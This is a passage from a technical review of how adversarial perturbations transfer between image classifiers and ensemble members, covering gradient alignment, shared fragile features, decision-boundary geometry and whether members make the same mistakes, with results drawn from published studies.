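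| Source of the attack | Member 1 fails at | Member 2 fails at | Member 3 fails at | Averaged score flips at | Majority vote flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| Member 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | never | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| Member 3 | 0.05 | never | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.05 |

Under the attack on member 3, the average of the three margins falls by (1 + 0.2 − 0.3)ε/3 = 0.3ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.033. Members 1 and 2 still classify the input correctly at that budget, but member 3's margin is negative enough to cancel theirs. The majority vote stays correct until member 1 also fails at ε = 0.05.

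At budgets between 0.01 and 0.017, every single-member attack fools its source, but none changes the combined answer under either rule. Ensembles are supposed to give this protection. In this example, it disappears before the budget doubles if the attacker picks member 1 as the source. If the attacker picks member 3, the vote does not change at budgets up to five times the one that fools the source.

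When all weights have the same size, transfer between two members depends only on the share of pixels where their weights have the same sign. If the signs match on 75% of the pixels and the margins are equal, an attack built on one member needs twice the budget of a direct attack to fool the other. At 60% it needs five times the budget, and at 51% fifty times. Random noise has little effect because its signs match those of any member's weights on about half of the pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, noise that adds or subtracts ε at random typically moves a margin only about 2% as much as a direct attack.

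The failure budgets in the table are symmetric only because the weights all have the same size. Suppose there are two pixels, and the first member has weights 0.9 and 0.1 while the second has weights 0.5 and −0.5. The attack on the first member lowers both pixels, which leaves the second member's margin unchanged. The attack on the second member lowers one pixel and raises the other, which reduces the first member's margin by 0.8ε. Measured transfer matrices can therefore be asymmetric even when the members have equal margins.

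### A direction that fools every linear member

Disagreement between members gives an ensemble only limited protection when the members are linear and trained on the same data. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) describe two linear classifiers that both separate the same set of points. The most natural attack on either one, a move at right angles to its boundary, never crosses the other's boundary. They then prove that some other direction always works against both.

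That direction comes from the max-margin classifier, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Let γ* be that distance and w* the classifier's weights, scaled to length 1. A standard result expresses w* in terms of the training points x_k and their labels y_k, which are +1 or −1:

$$w^* = \sum_k \alpha_k y_k x_k, \qquad \alpha_k \geq 0, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k y_k = 0$$

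Now take any other linear classifier, with weights w and constant b, that gets every training point right with a margin of at least γ. Its product with w* is

$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_k \alpha_k y_k (w \cdot x_k + b) \;\geq\; \gamma \sum_k \alpha_k \;>\; 0$$

Adding b inside the brackets changes nothing, because the α_k y_k sum to zero. The product is always positive, so a large enough step along w* towards the wrong side fools every such classifier on every training point. The α_k add up to 1/γ*, so a step slightly longer than γ*·(m/γ) is enough for a point with margin m. A step of about γ* is enough for the closest training points, while a point with ten times the classifier's smallest margin may need a step ten times as long.

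Charles and colleagues extend the result to linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same data source. With high probability, one direction fools both classifiers on a large part of both samples if each classifier is confidently right on well over half of its own sample. They also prove a version for some two-layer networks of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged.

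Ensemble members can share a weakness even when an attack on one member fails to transfer. The attack follows that member's gradient, which may point well away from the shared direction. Even in the 20-pixel example, all three members have positive weights on pixels 14 to 20, and an attack on all members at once can exploit that.

### From linear members to deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that much of this carries over to deep networks, because deep networks are closer to linear than people had assumed. Designers choose ReLU and maxout units because their nearly linear behaviour makes networks easier to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to operate mostly where the sigmoid curve is close to straight. On this view, a perturbation fools a network if it has a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss and ε is large enough, and the exact point where the perturbed input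 lands matters much less.

The most direct evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a plot for a single MNIST image of a 4. As ε increases along the fast gradient sign direction, the ten logits of a maxout network follow nearly straight lines with occasional bends, and the wrong labels persist over wide ranges of ε. Adversarial examples along this line therefore form long stretches instead of isolated points, so a second network has a good chance of being wrong somewhere on the same stretch.

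Two networks may have similar gradients because, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggest, trained networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. To test this, they took images that had fooled a deep maxout network and showed them to a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear up to its last step, and to an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. Both rates are far above the 11% expected from picking among nine wrong digits at random. The higher rate for the more linear classifier is consistent with the explanation, though Goodfellow and colleagues say linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

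"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for an ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. An attack on one network at ε = 0.25 gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for an attack designed against all twelve. The ensemble therefore provided very little protection, but the linear formula would predict much the same, because the perturbation was large and the networks were very similar.

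Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the corresponding formula for any differentiable classifier. They define transfer as the loss of the target on an image that the attacker computed from the source, and they approximate this loss by a straight line. Let g_i and g_j be the input gradients of the source and the target. With an ℓ2 budget, the best attack on the source moves a distance ε along g_i. The target's loss then rises by

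$$\Delta \ell_j \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|_2} = \varepsilon\, \|g_j\|_2 \cos\theta_{ij} \;\leq\; \varepsilon\, \|g_j\|_2$$

where θ_ij is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is the rise from a direct attack on the target. The cosine is the gradient alignment, and it gives the fraction of that rise which transfer achieves. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack uses the signs of g_i and the same reasoning leads back to the product in the linear example, with g_j in place of w_j.

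Besides the budget, the formula depends on the size of the target's gradient, which the source does not affect, and on how well the source's and target's gradients align. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor outside the formula: how much the source's loss at a given point changes when the source is retrained from scratch on new data. If it changes a lot, the attack may reach a peak in the loss that exists only for that network.

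They tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s, training the targets on 5,900 images and the sources on a different 5,900, with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 2 and 5. At a budget of 1, attacks transferred better between pairs with better-aligned gradients. They measured transfer as the target's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under a direct attack. Attacks from sources with strong regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother functions, transferred better on average than attacks from weakly regularised ones, most visibly at a budget of 2. Attacks also had to change the image more to fool these smoother sources. Training the sources on only a fifth of the data made little difference.

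The gradient-size factor can mislead because the formula describes the loss, not the label. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes its margins and their gradients ten times larger but leaves every decision the same. A large gradient therefore indicates vulnerability only when it is large relative to the margin. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues compare gradient sizes only between models of the same type. In their tests, the classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable.

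### Nearly orthogonal gradients and similar boundaries

Measurements on larger networks seem to contradict this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, computed the input gradients of five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04. Even the ResNets, which share a design and differ mainly in depth, had nearly orthogonal gradients. If the networks were linear, with equal margins and gradients of equal size, a cosine of 0.02 would mean that a transferred attack needs a perturbation 50 times as large as a direct attack does.

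Yet a single step along one network's gradient fooled the other networks on 75% to 93% of the photographs. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 23 on the 0–255 scale, more than even a 16/255 budget permits. Gaussian noise of the same size fooled the networks on only 14% to 33%, so the direction of the step mattered.

Liu and colleagues also mapped the decision boundaries by recording each network's label at every point of a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis of the plane was the gradient of VGG-16, and the other was a random orthogonal direction. The correctly labelled region had a similar outline for all five networks and was narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. Close to the photograph, the first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Further out, their labels differed.

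How can the boundaries match when the gradients don't? A gradient describes the slope at one point, while the position of the boundary depends on everything that happens to the margin along the way. An invented example makes this concrete. Let the margins of two members, at distance t along some path, be

$$m_1(t) = 1 - t + 0.05\sin(100t), \qquad m_2(t) = 1 - t - 0.05\sin(100t)$$

At t = 0, the first margin has slope +4 and the second has slope −6, so the two gradients point in opposite directions, but both margins cross zero between t = 0.95 and t = 1.05. The ripples largely determine the slopes but barely move the crossing points. If deep networks share a slowly changing trend and each adds its own ripples, their gradients at an image can be almost orthogonal even though their boundaries lie close together.

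A cosine of 0.02 is also larger than it looks. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative. With a cosine of 0.02, a change of 23 per pixel includes a component of about 0.5 per pixel along the target's own gradient. In the same study, direct attacks succeeded with changes of 1.2 to 1.6 per pixel, and smaller ones might also have worked, since the attacks were not designed to find the minimum. The component along the target's gradient may therefore explain a good part of the transfer when changes are this large, though the figures are too rough to say how much.

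The picture of the anemone fish shows only one plane through one image. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023) later supported part of what it shows with more ImageNet data in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*. They compared two Inception networks and found an average gradient cosine of 0.016 at the original image. They then moved the image in random directions until it reached the source network's decision boundary, and compared the gradients there. The cosine was 0.018 using one boundary point and 0.023 when they averaged the source's gradients over 20 boundary points. The gradients are slightly more alike near the boundary but still almost orthogonal, which suggests that the boundaries of different networks are much more similar in their distance from the image than in their orientation.

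Small gains in alignment still seem to matter. Zeng and colleagues found that the distance to the second network's boundary averaged 39.6 on the 0–255 scale along the signs of the source's ordinary gradient. The distance fell to 21.2 when they used the averaged boundary gradients instead.

### How many directions do two networks share?

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many independent directions fool a network at a given budget, and how many of these also fool a second network. Suppose that a perturbation of length ε fools the source if it raises the loss by at least γ. If the loss is roughly linear with gradient g, the perturbation must have a cosine of at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖) with g. For directions at right angles to one another, the squared cosines with g add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/α² of them can qualify.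 Tramèr and his co-authors show how to construct this many, up to the number of pixels d:

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2}{\gamma}\right)^{2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right)$$

Under this approximation, doubling the budget quadruples the number of available orthogonal directions. Nobody knows in advance how large γ must be, so the experimenters tried several values and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations.

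"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" counts the orthogonal directions in which a perturbation fools a source network, and how many of them also fool a target network. The experiments used MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 5, about three times the average perturbation that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool their classifier. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the source, and 24.87 of those also fooled the target. Random combinations of such directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Fewer directions transferred between two convolutional networks, where 15.18 fooled the source and only 2.24 of those also fooled the target. Random combinations still fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time.

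The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions comes from the fully connected pair. It is the number of constructed directions that also fooled the target, and a different set of directions could give a different number, since the construction starts from the source's gradient. The angles may be more useful than the count. With 44 directions, each is about 81 degrees from the source's gradient, yet all of them fool the source. When the perturbation budget is well above the minimum needed to fool a network, an attack can succeed even if it is nearly at right angles to that network's gradient.

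Some shared directions can be found without a network. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, then shifted each digit along this difference by a length of 4 towards the other class. The digits stayed readable, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
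| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They also measured the distance between two networks' boundaries along straight lines from each test image. The lines ran towards the nearest test image of another class, an adversarial example, or a random point. Along each line, they recorded the distance at which each model's label changed. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the source model's boundary in all three kinds of direction.

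In the adversarial direction, the average distance to the source's boundary was 1.64 for a pair of ordinary neural networks, and the average gap between the source's and target's boundaries was 0.32. On average, an attack that goes about 20% further than the source's boundary would therefore reach the target's too. In the 20-pixel example, the attack on member 1 has to go 100% further to reach member 2 and 400% further to reach member 3, so these MNIST networks were much more alike than the invented members. The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the source was a support vector machine, another type of classifier, which the paper attributes to the way its version handles several classes.

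### Why the smallest successful perturbations transfer worst

If an attacker of the 20-pixel ensemble stops as soon as the source fails, just past ε = 0.01, no other member fails, whichever member is the source. Minimum-distortion attacks also stop when the source fails, and they perturb the input in the direction of the source's nearest boundary. The source is therefore likely to be unusually weak in that direction, and there's little reason for another member to be just as weak there.

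Liu and colleagues produced both kinds of perturbation with the same optimiser on the same 100 photographs, changing only the step size, and every perturbation fooled its source model.

| Average change per pixel (0–255 scale) | Transfer rate to the other four networks |
|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% to 16% |
| 22.5 to 23.8 | 61% to 95% |

The size of the gap may not be the only reason. On the plane through the anemone fish image, the region that VGG-16 labelled correctly contained a small hole where it gave a wrong label. None of the other four networks had such a hole. An attack that looks for a nearby error tends to land in a hole like this, while a larger perturbation goes past it and crosses the outer boundary, which the networks share.

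An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of image space. The researchers searched for perturbations that fool the source without leaving the region containing the original image, and found one for 93% of the test digits. These transferred at a rate of 17%, compared with 95% for a single large step along the gradient. The low rate is somewhat surprising under the linear explanation, since the linear formula is exact for the source within such a region. The perturbations probably transferred poorly because they stayed too close to the original image.

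Demontis and colleagues chose an attack that, like PGD, makes the source model as confident as possible in the wrong class within the perturbation budget. They chose it because researchers widely accept that such attacks transfer better.

### Where the linear picture fails

The linear formulas assume that the gradient at the original image still describes the target at the perturbed image. Demontis and colleagues expect this to hold for small budgets, and for larger ones only if the classifier is close to linear or has little curvature. In a curved network, a member can fail and then recover as the perturbation grows. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along the gradient of VGG-16 and tracked the label ResNet-152 gave it. The label soon became wrong, then right again, and switched several more times before it stayed wrong. With a linear target, it would have switched only once. So a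 perturbation that transfers at one budget may fail to transfer at a slightly larger one, even when transfer generally increases with the budget.

The effect of curvature is also visible when moving against the gradient of the loss. At first, this makes a network more certain of the correct class, but on the plane through the anemone fish, continuing in that direction led to a wrong label after a much shorter distance than moving in the random direction did.

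A linear estimate of the loss can also fail because the loss is saturated, or nearly flat. With two classes and a margin of z, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), and at z = 10 its slope has a magnitude of only about 0.00005. If a perturbation lowers the margin by 12, to −2, the linear estimate of the new loss is about 0.0006, but the actual loss is 2.1 and the network is wrong. The 20-pixel example avoids this error by applying the linear formula to the margin instead of the loss.

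If the source member is saturated, the attacker may get no usable direction from it, as happened with the defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Such a member would look like a poor source under ordinary PGD, even if attacks from other members could easily fool it.

A related effect can make a transferred attack more effective than a direct one. Under the formula's upper bound, a transferred attack cannot raise a target's loss more than a direct attack does. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested their adversarially trained maxout network, however, direct attacks gave an error rate of 17.9%, and attacks transferred from the original network gave a slightly higher rate of 19.6%. In the other direction, attacks computed from the adversarially trained network gave the original one an error rate of 40.9%.

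Tramèr and colleagues explain such cases by gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient near the image less useful to an attacker but leaves the boundary roughly where it was. In their tests, adversarial training of the target widened the average gap between the boundaries in the adversarial direction from 0.32 to 0.63. An attack would still have to move the image only about 2.3 in total, well within the budget of 5. An ensemble that includes such a member may seem much better protected when the tester attacks only that member than when the tester attacks one of the others.

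Models' decision boundaries are not always close, either. Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which two accurate models are both easy to fool, but attacks don't transfer between them. On ordinary MNIST images of 3s and 7s, attacks of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then changed two pixels at the centre of every image so that the two values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model can't use this difference, because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the class from the sign of the product.

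After training on the altered images, the linear model was still vulnerable to ordinary gradient attacks, and changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic model. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, so the experimenters had to combine the perturbations to fool both models at once.

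## Features shared by all members and flaws peculiar to one

Tramèr and colleagues blocked transfer by adding to the images a pattern that only one of the two models could use. Similarly, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a perturbation transfers between ordinary networks when it reverses a pattern that both use.

### Predictive patterns that a small change can reverse

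They argue that images contain many patterns that help to predict the class, and that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse some of them. Training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, whether or not a person could see it, so the network learns fragile patterns along with sturdy ones such as ears and tails. Networks trained separately on data from the same source are likely to learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool several networks.

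Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns for a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if its product with the label y is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after the worst change the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

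If a feature's average product is 0.8 and an attacker can shift the feature by at most 0.1, the average stays at 0.7 or above, so the feature is robust. If another feature's average is 0.3 and the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy on unaltered images. Which features count as robust depends on the attack budget ε. If the shifts grow in proportion to the budget, even the first feature stops being robust at ten times the budget.

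To test whether fragile features make networks vulnerable, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of the CIFAR-10 training set containing mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 48.2% under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% accuracy under the same attack. Changing only the training data therefore removed much of the vulnerability.

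### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Their best-known experiment tests whether the perturbations themselves contain useful features:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Run 100 steps of PGD on each training image to make that network output a chosen wrong class. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
3. Relabel the altered image with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

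To a person, the new training set is full of errors, such as a dog labelled "cat". If the perturbation were a meaningless quirk of the original network, the new network should learn nothing from it that helps with real cats. In fact, it did far better than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10:

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
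| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class always the next in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results for random classes overstate the contribution of fragile features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the labels, but the attack then moves it slightly towards each new label, which gives the network a weak but real cue. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy on the randomly relabelled set.

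The last row of the table avoids this problem. When every cat becomes a "dog", the robust feature is still about 0.9 on those images, so a network that relies on it learns to call cats dogs and fails the test. Ilyas and colleagues checked how often this happened by shifting the test labels in the same way. The new network gave the shifted label on 16.2% of test images and the correct label on 43.7%, so the ordinary network's fragile features were strong enough to outweigh the visible content of the images. When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations instead, the figures were 65.5% and 5.8%.

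A network can also learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that the same process occurs in both experiments. If a mediocre network labels a horse on grass as a frog because the background is green, a new network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs. Wrong labels can pass one network's features to another in this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a second network can learn the first one's fragile features, but weaker evidence that it would learn the same ones from ordinary data.

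Ilyas and colleagues also tested transfer directly. They trained five network architectures on the relabelled images made from a ResNet-50, and measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the relabelled images, as the argument predicts. However, five architectures and one source network are not much evidence, and an architecture similar to the ResNet-50 might score highly on both measures for other reasons.

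### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to find perturbations without these shared features. Ordinary PGD towards the class "plane" might make a photograph of a dog bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and other networks would respond to the blue as well. To discourage such changes, Nakkiran added ten helper networks to the attack. With L_s for the loss of the source, L_i for the loss of helper i, y for the correct class and t for the chosen wrong one, the altered PGD minimises

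$$L_s(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L_i(x', y)$$

Lowering the first term moves the source's prediction towards the wrong class, and lowering the second keeps the helpers predicting the correct one. The source and the helpers were all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Nakkiran ran ten steps of each attack, then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack. He also repeated the relabelling experiment, using the next class in the list as the wrong class.

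| Attack | Source gives wrong class t | New network gives t | Network trained on relabelled images: correct label | Same network: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Altered PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Altered PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The altered attack fooled the source almost as often as ordinary PGD did, but it hardly ever moved the new network to the same wrong class. This measure doesn't count any cases where the new network chose a different wrong class, although the second term of the objective makes those less likely. A network trained on the resulting images learned to associate their visible content with the shifted label. The perturbations apparently contained nothing useful enough to compete with that content.

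A simpler version of this attack works on the 20-pixel ensemble from the previous section. Lowering pixels 1 to 13 by ε and raising pixels 14 to 20 by ε reduces member 1's margin by 0.3ε but increases the margins of members 2 and 3 by 0.2ε and 0.5ε. Member 1 fails at ε = 0.033 because of a flaw the other two don't have. The three members also share a weakness, since lowering only pixels 14 to 20, where all the weights are positive, makes all of them fail at ε = 0.029.

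Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's result. They write that they never meant to claim that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features, and the original paper already notes that other causes are possible. They also point out that his perturbations don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing useful from them, which fits the trend from the five-architecture test. On their account, his experiment therefore strengthens the evidence linking transfer to shared features.

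Avoiding the weaknesses of ten helper networks lowered transfer to an eleventh network, which the attack had never used, from 52.1% to 0.8%. Networks with the same architecture and training data must therefore respond to many of the same patterns, because transfer would not have fallen so far if each network had its own unrelated weaknesses.

Nakkiran also shows that a network can acquire flaws even when a robust classifier exists for the data. He generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly even under ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, perturbations of ε = 0.01 changed its predictions on almost every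 test image. Memorising the wrong labels had evidently moved its decision boundary close to ordinary images.

### How common is each kind?

Nakkiran concludes that "bugs are abundant", and in one sense they are. At 8/255, the altered attack found a perturbation for nearly every image that fooled the source network without moving the new network to the same wrong class. Ordinary PGD found a perturbation that moved both networks to the same wrong class for about half of the images. If both tests used the same images, at least about half of them had both kinds of perturbation within that budget.

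These success rates do not measure what share of all possible perturbations each kind makes up. The altered attack used ten other networks to find its perturbations, whereas an attacker who runs ordinary PGD on one member has no reason to avoid features that the rest of the ensemble uses. A single perturbation can also combine such features with flaws that only the source has. A perturbation that fails to fool another member may exploit the source's own flaws, or it may change a shared feature too little.

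Attacks that look for the smallest successful change are the most likely to exploit a flaw that is present for only part of training. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes through the data and attacked the final version with DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The perturbations did not transfer even to the same network saved after 80 passes. The flaws may have appeared late in training, or the decision boundary may have moved slightly, which would also make attacks that stop just past it fail.

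The proportion of features that members have in common also depends on how the members were made. In the experiment by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the shared labels may have passed some of the ResNet-18's features on to all the classifiers, which would explain why the same inputs then fooled more of them.

### Whether members make the same mistake

When the members of an ensemble vote, the result depends on which wrong labels they output as well as on how many members are wrong. Suppose three of five members misclassify a photograph of a dog. If all three output "cat", "cat" wins by three votes to two. If they output "cat", "frog" and "horse", "dog" still wins with two votes.

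Shared features should often lead members to the same wrong label, and the three ResNets that first mistook the anemone fish for an orange fit this expectation. But members agree on a wrong label much less often when the attacker chooses it. For each of 100 photographs, Liu and colleagues picked a wrong label far in meaning from the correct one and made one network output it with changes of about 23 per pixel on the 0–255 scale. The other networks output that label on 0% to 4% of the photographs, although attacks of the same size that accepted any wrong label had fooled them on most.

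This difference also appeared on Clarifai, a commercial image classifier whose training data and design Liu and colleagues did not know. They altered images so that VGG-16 would give each one a chosen wrong label. Clarifai gave 57% of these images labels unrelated to the photograph, but gave only 2% labels close to the chosen one. This is probably because an attack without a chosen label can move an image towards whichever wrong class is nearest, and the nearest class is often the same for several networks. An attack towards a distant class may have to rely on weaknesses that only the source network has.

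Waseda and colleagues measured this using images that both networks originally classified correctly and that the attack made the source misclassify. They sorted the target's answers into correct answers, the same mistakes as the source, and different mistakes. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger colour photographs), most of the target's errors were the same mistakes as the source's. Targets that made more errors also made the same mistake more often, with a correlation above 0.99. Part of that correlation is automatic, because same mistakes make up most of the errors.

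Even two networks trained on STL-10 with the same architecture and initial weights made different mistakes on around 20% of the images when the attacker took a single gradient step toward a chosen wrong label.

Waseda and colleagues also raised the perturbation budget gradually on CIFAR-10. Same mistakes became more common, while different mistakes stayed almost constant or increased. A larger budget therefore doesn't make all the members agree on a wrong label. But where different mistakes stay constant, the added errors are same mistakes, which do the most damage to a vote.

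*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) proposes that one perturbation can contain features of several wrong classes, and that networks weight these features differently. Its supplement illustrates this with two linear classifiers that use the same d weak features, each only slightly related to the label. Classifier A's weights rise from 1 to d across the features, while classifier B's fall from d to 1. With 1,000 features and an average signal of 0.11 against noise with a standard deviation of 1, both are more than 99% accurate. If an attacker reverses the signal in the first 500 features, A is still right more than 90% of the time because it relies mainly on the other 500, but B is right less than 10% of the time. Reversing the signal in all 1,000 features would make both classifiers wrong more than 99% of the time, with no larger change to any single feature.

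To look for such mixtures in images, Waseda and colleagues used an attack that tries to make two networks misclassify the same image, each as a different randomly chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 1, it made a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 predict their assigned classes on 95.4% of the images. For two ResNet-18s that had started from the same weights, it succeeded on 92.0%. They then labelled the images in two ways, once with each network's wrong classes, and trained new networks on each version.

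| Labels used for training | New ResNet-18, accuracy on the original test set | New VGG-16, accuracy on the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class chosen for the ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Wrong class chosen for the VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

Waseda and colleagues conclude that the same images contain features of both classes. Three of the four results support this. In the fourth, a new ResNet-18 did no better than guessing after training on labels from which a VGG-16 had learned a great deal. The wrong classes were random, so some of the accuracy may also come from the leakage of robust features that Goh described.

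The source and target may respond to related features even when they give different wrong labels. On a dataset of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700, the two networks often chose different wrong variants from the same manufacturer. The perturbation may have made the aircraft look like a Boeing to both networks, which then chose different Boeing variants. When the attacker chose the wrong variant, only 6.0% to 9.8% of a VGG-16's errors matched those of the ResNet-18 under attack, compared with about 1% by chance.

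If transfer depends on shared features, an attack that has to fool two networks should rely on those features more than an attack on one. Waseda and colleagues used PGD to push 5,000 CIFAR-10 images towards a chosen class, attacking either a ResNet-18 alone or a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, and tested the results on a VGG-16. Adding the DenseNet-121 increased same mistakes from 426 to 842 and reduced different mistakes from 250 to 216. It also increased the number of images that failed to fool the ResNet-18 from 414 to 1,988, which is consistent with the attack relying less on flaws that only the ResNet-18 had.

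### Shared perturbations that must exist

Under some assumptions about the data, two accurate classifiers must have some adversarial perturbations in common. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a function g generates every image from a list z of d random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The paper also assumes that g is smooth, so that similar lists produce similar images. In the simplest case, moving z by a distance r changes the image by at most Lr in the ℓ2 norm, for some constant L.

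Let f and h be two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the images. This holds if each has an error rate of at most δ/2. Suppose also that no class makes up more than a share ½ − δ of either classifier's answers. Their Theorem 3 then gives a lower bound on the share of images for which a single perturbation v, no longer than η, changes the answers of both classifiers:

$$P(\text{such a } v \text{ exists}) \;\geq\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} - 2\delta$$

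The reason is the geometry of the normal distribution. Suppose both classifiers label an image "dog". Since "dog" is not too common a label and the classifiers rarely disagree, at least half of all images get some other label from both. In a normal distribution, almost every point lies within a short distance of any region that contains half the probability. A small change to z therefore usually leads to an image that neither classifier labels "dog", and because g is smooth, the change to the image is also small.

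If each classifier has an error rate of 1%, then δ is 0.02, and the bound is 0.79 at η = 2L and 0.95 at η = 3L. Whether 2L is small depends on the generator. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical length is about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then 20% of an image's length for d = 100 but only 2% for d = 10,000, so the theorem guarantees subtle shared perturbations only if the data are both smooth and high-dimensional. Fawzi and colleagues point out that in that case the same argument applies to any classifier, including human vision. If people withstand such small changes, natural images can't fit the theorem's assumptions.

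The theorem also does not show how to find v. It uses no gradients, and it allows the two classifiers to assign different wrong labels. PGD on one member follows that member's gradient for a fixed number of steps, and the resulting perturbation may not work on the others. Nakkiran's altered attack, for instance, nearly always fooled its source network but did not move a new network to the chosen class.

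## How transfer grows with the size of the perturbation

One way to isolate the effect of size is to take a perturbation that fools one network, test it on other networks, then enlarge it without changing its direction and test it again. Szegedy and colleagues did this with three small fully connected networks, each trained on one half of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Networks A and B have different layer sizes and were trained on the first half. Network C has the same layer sizes as A but was trained on the second half. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits.

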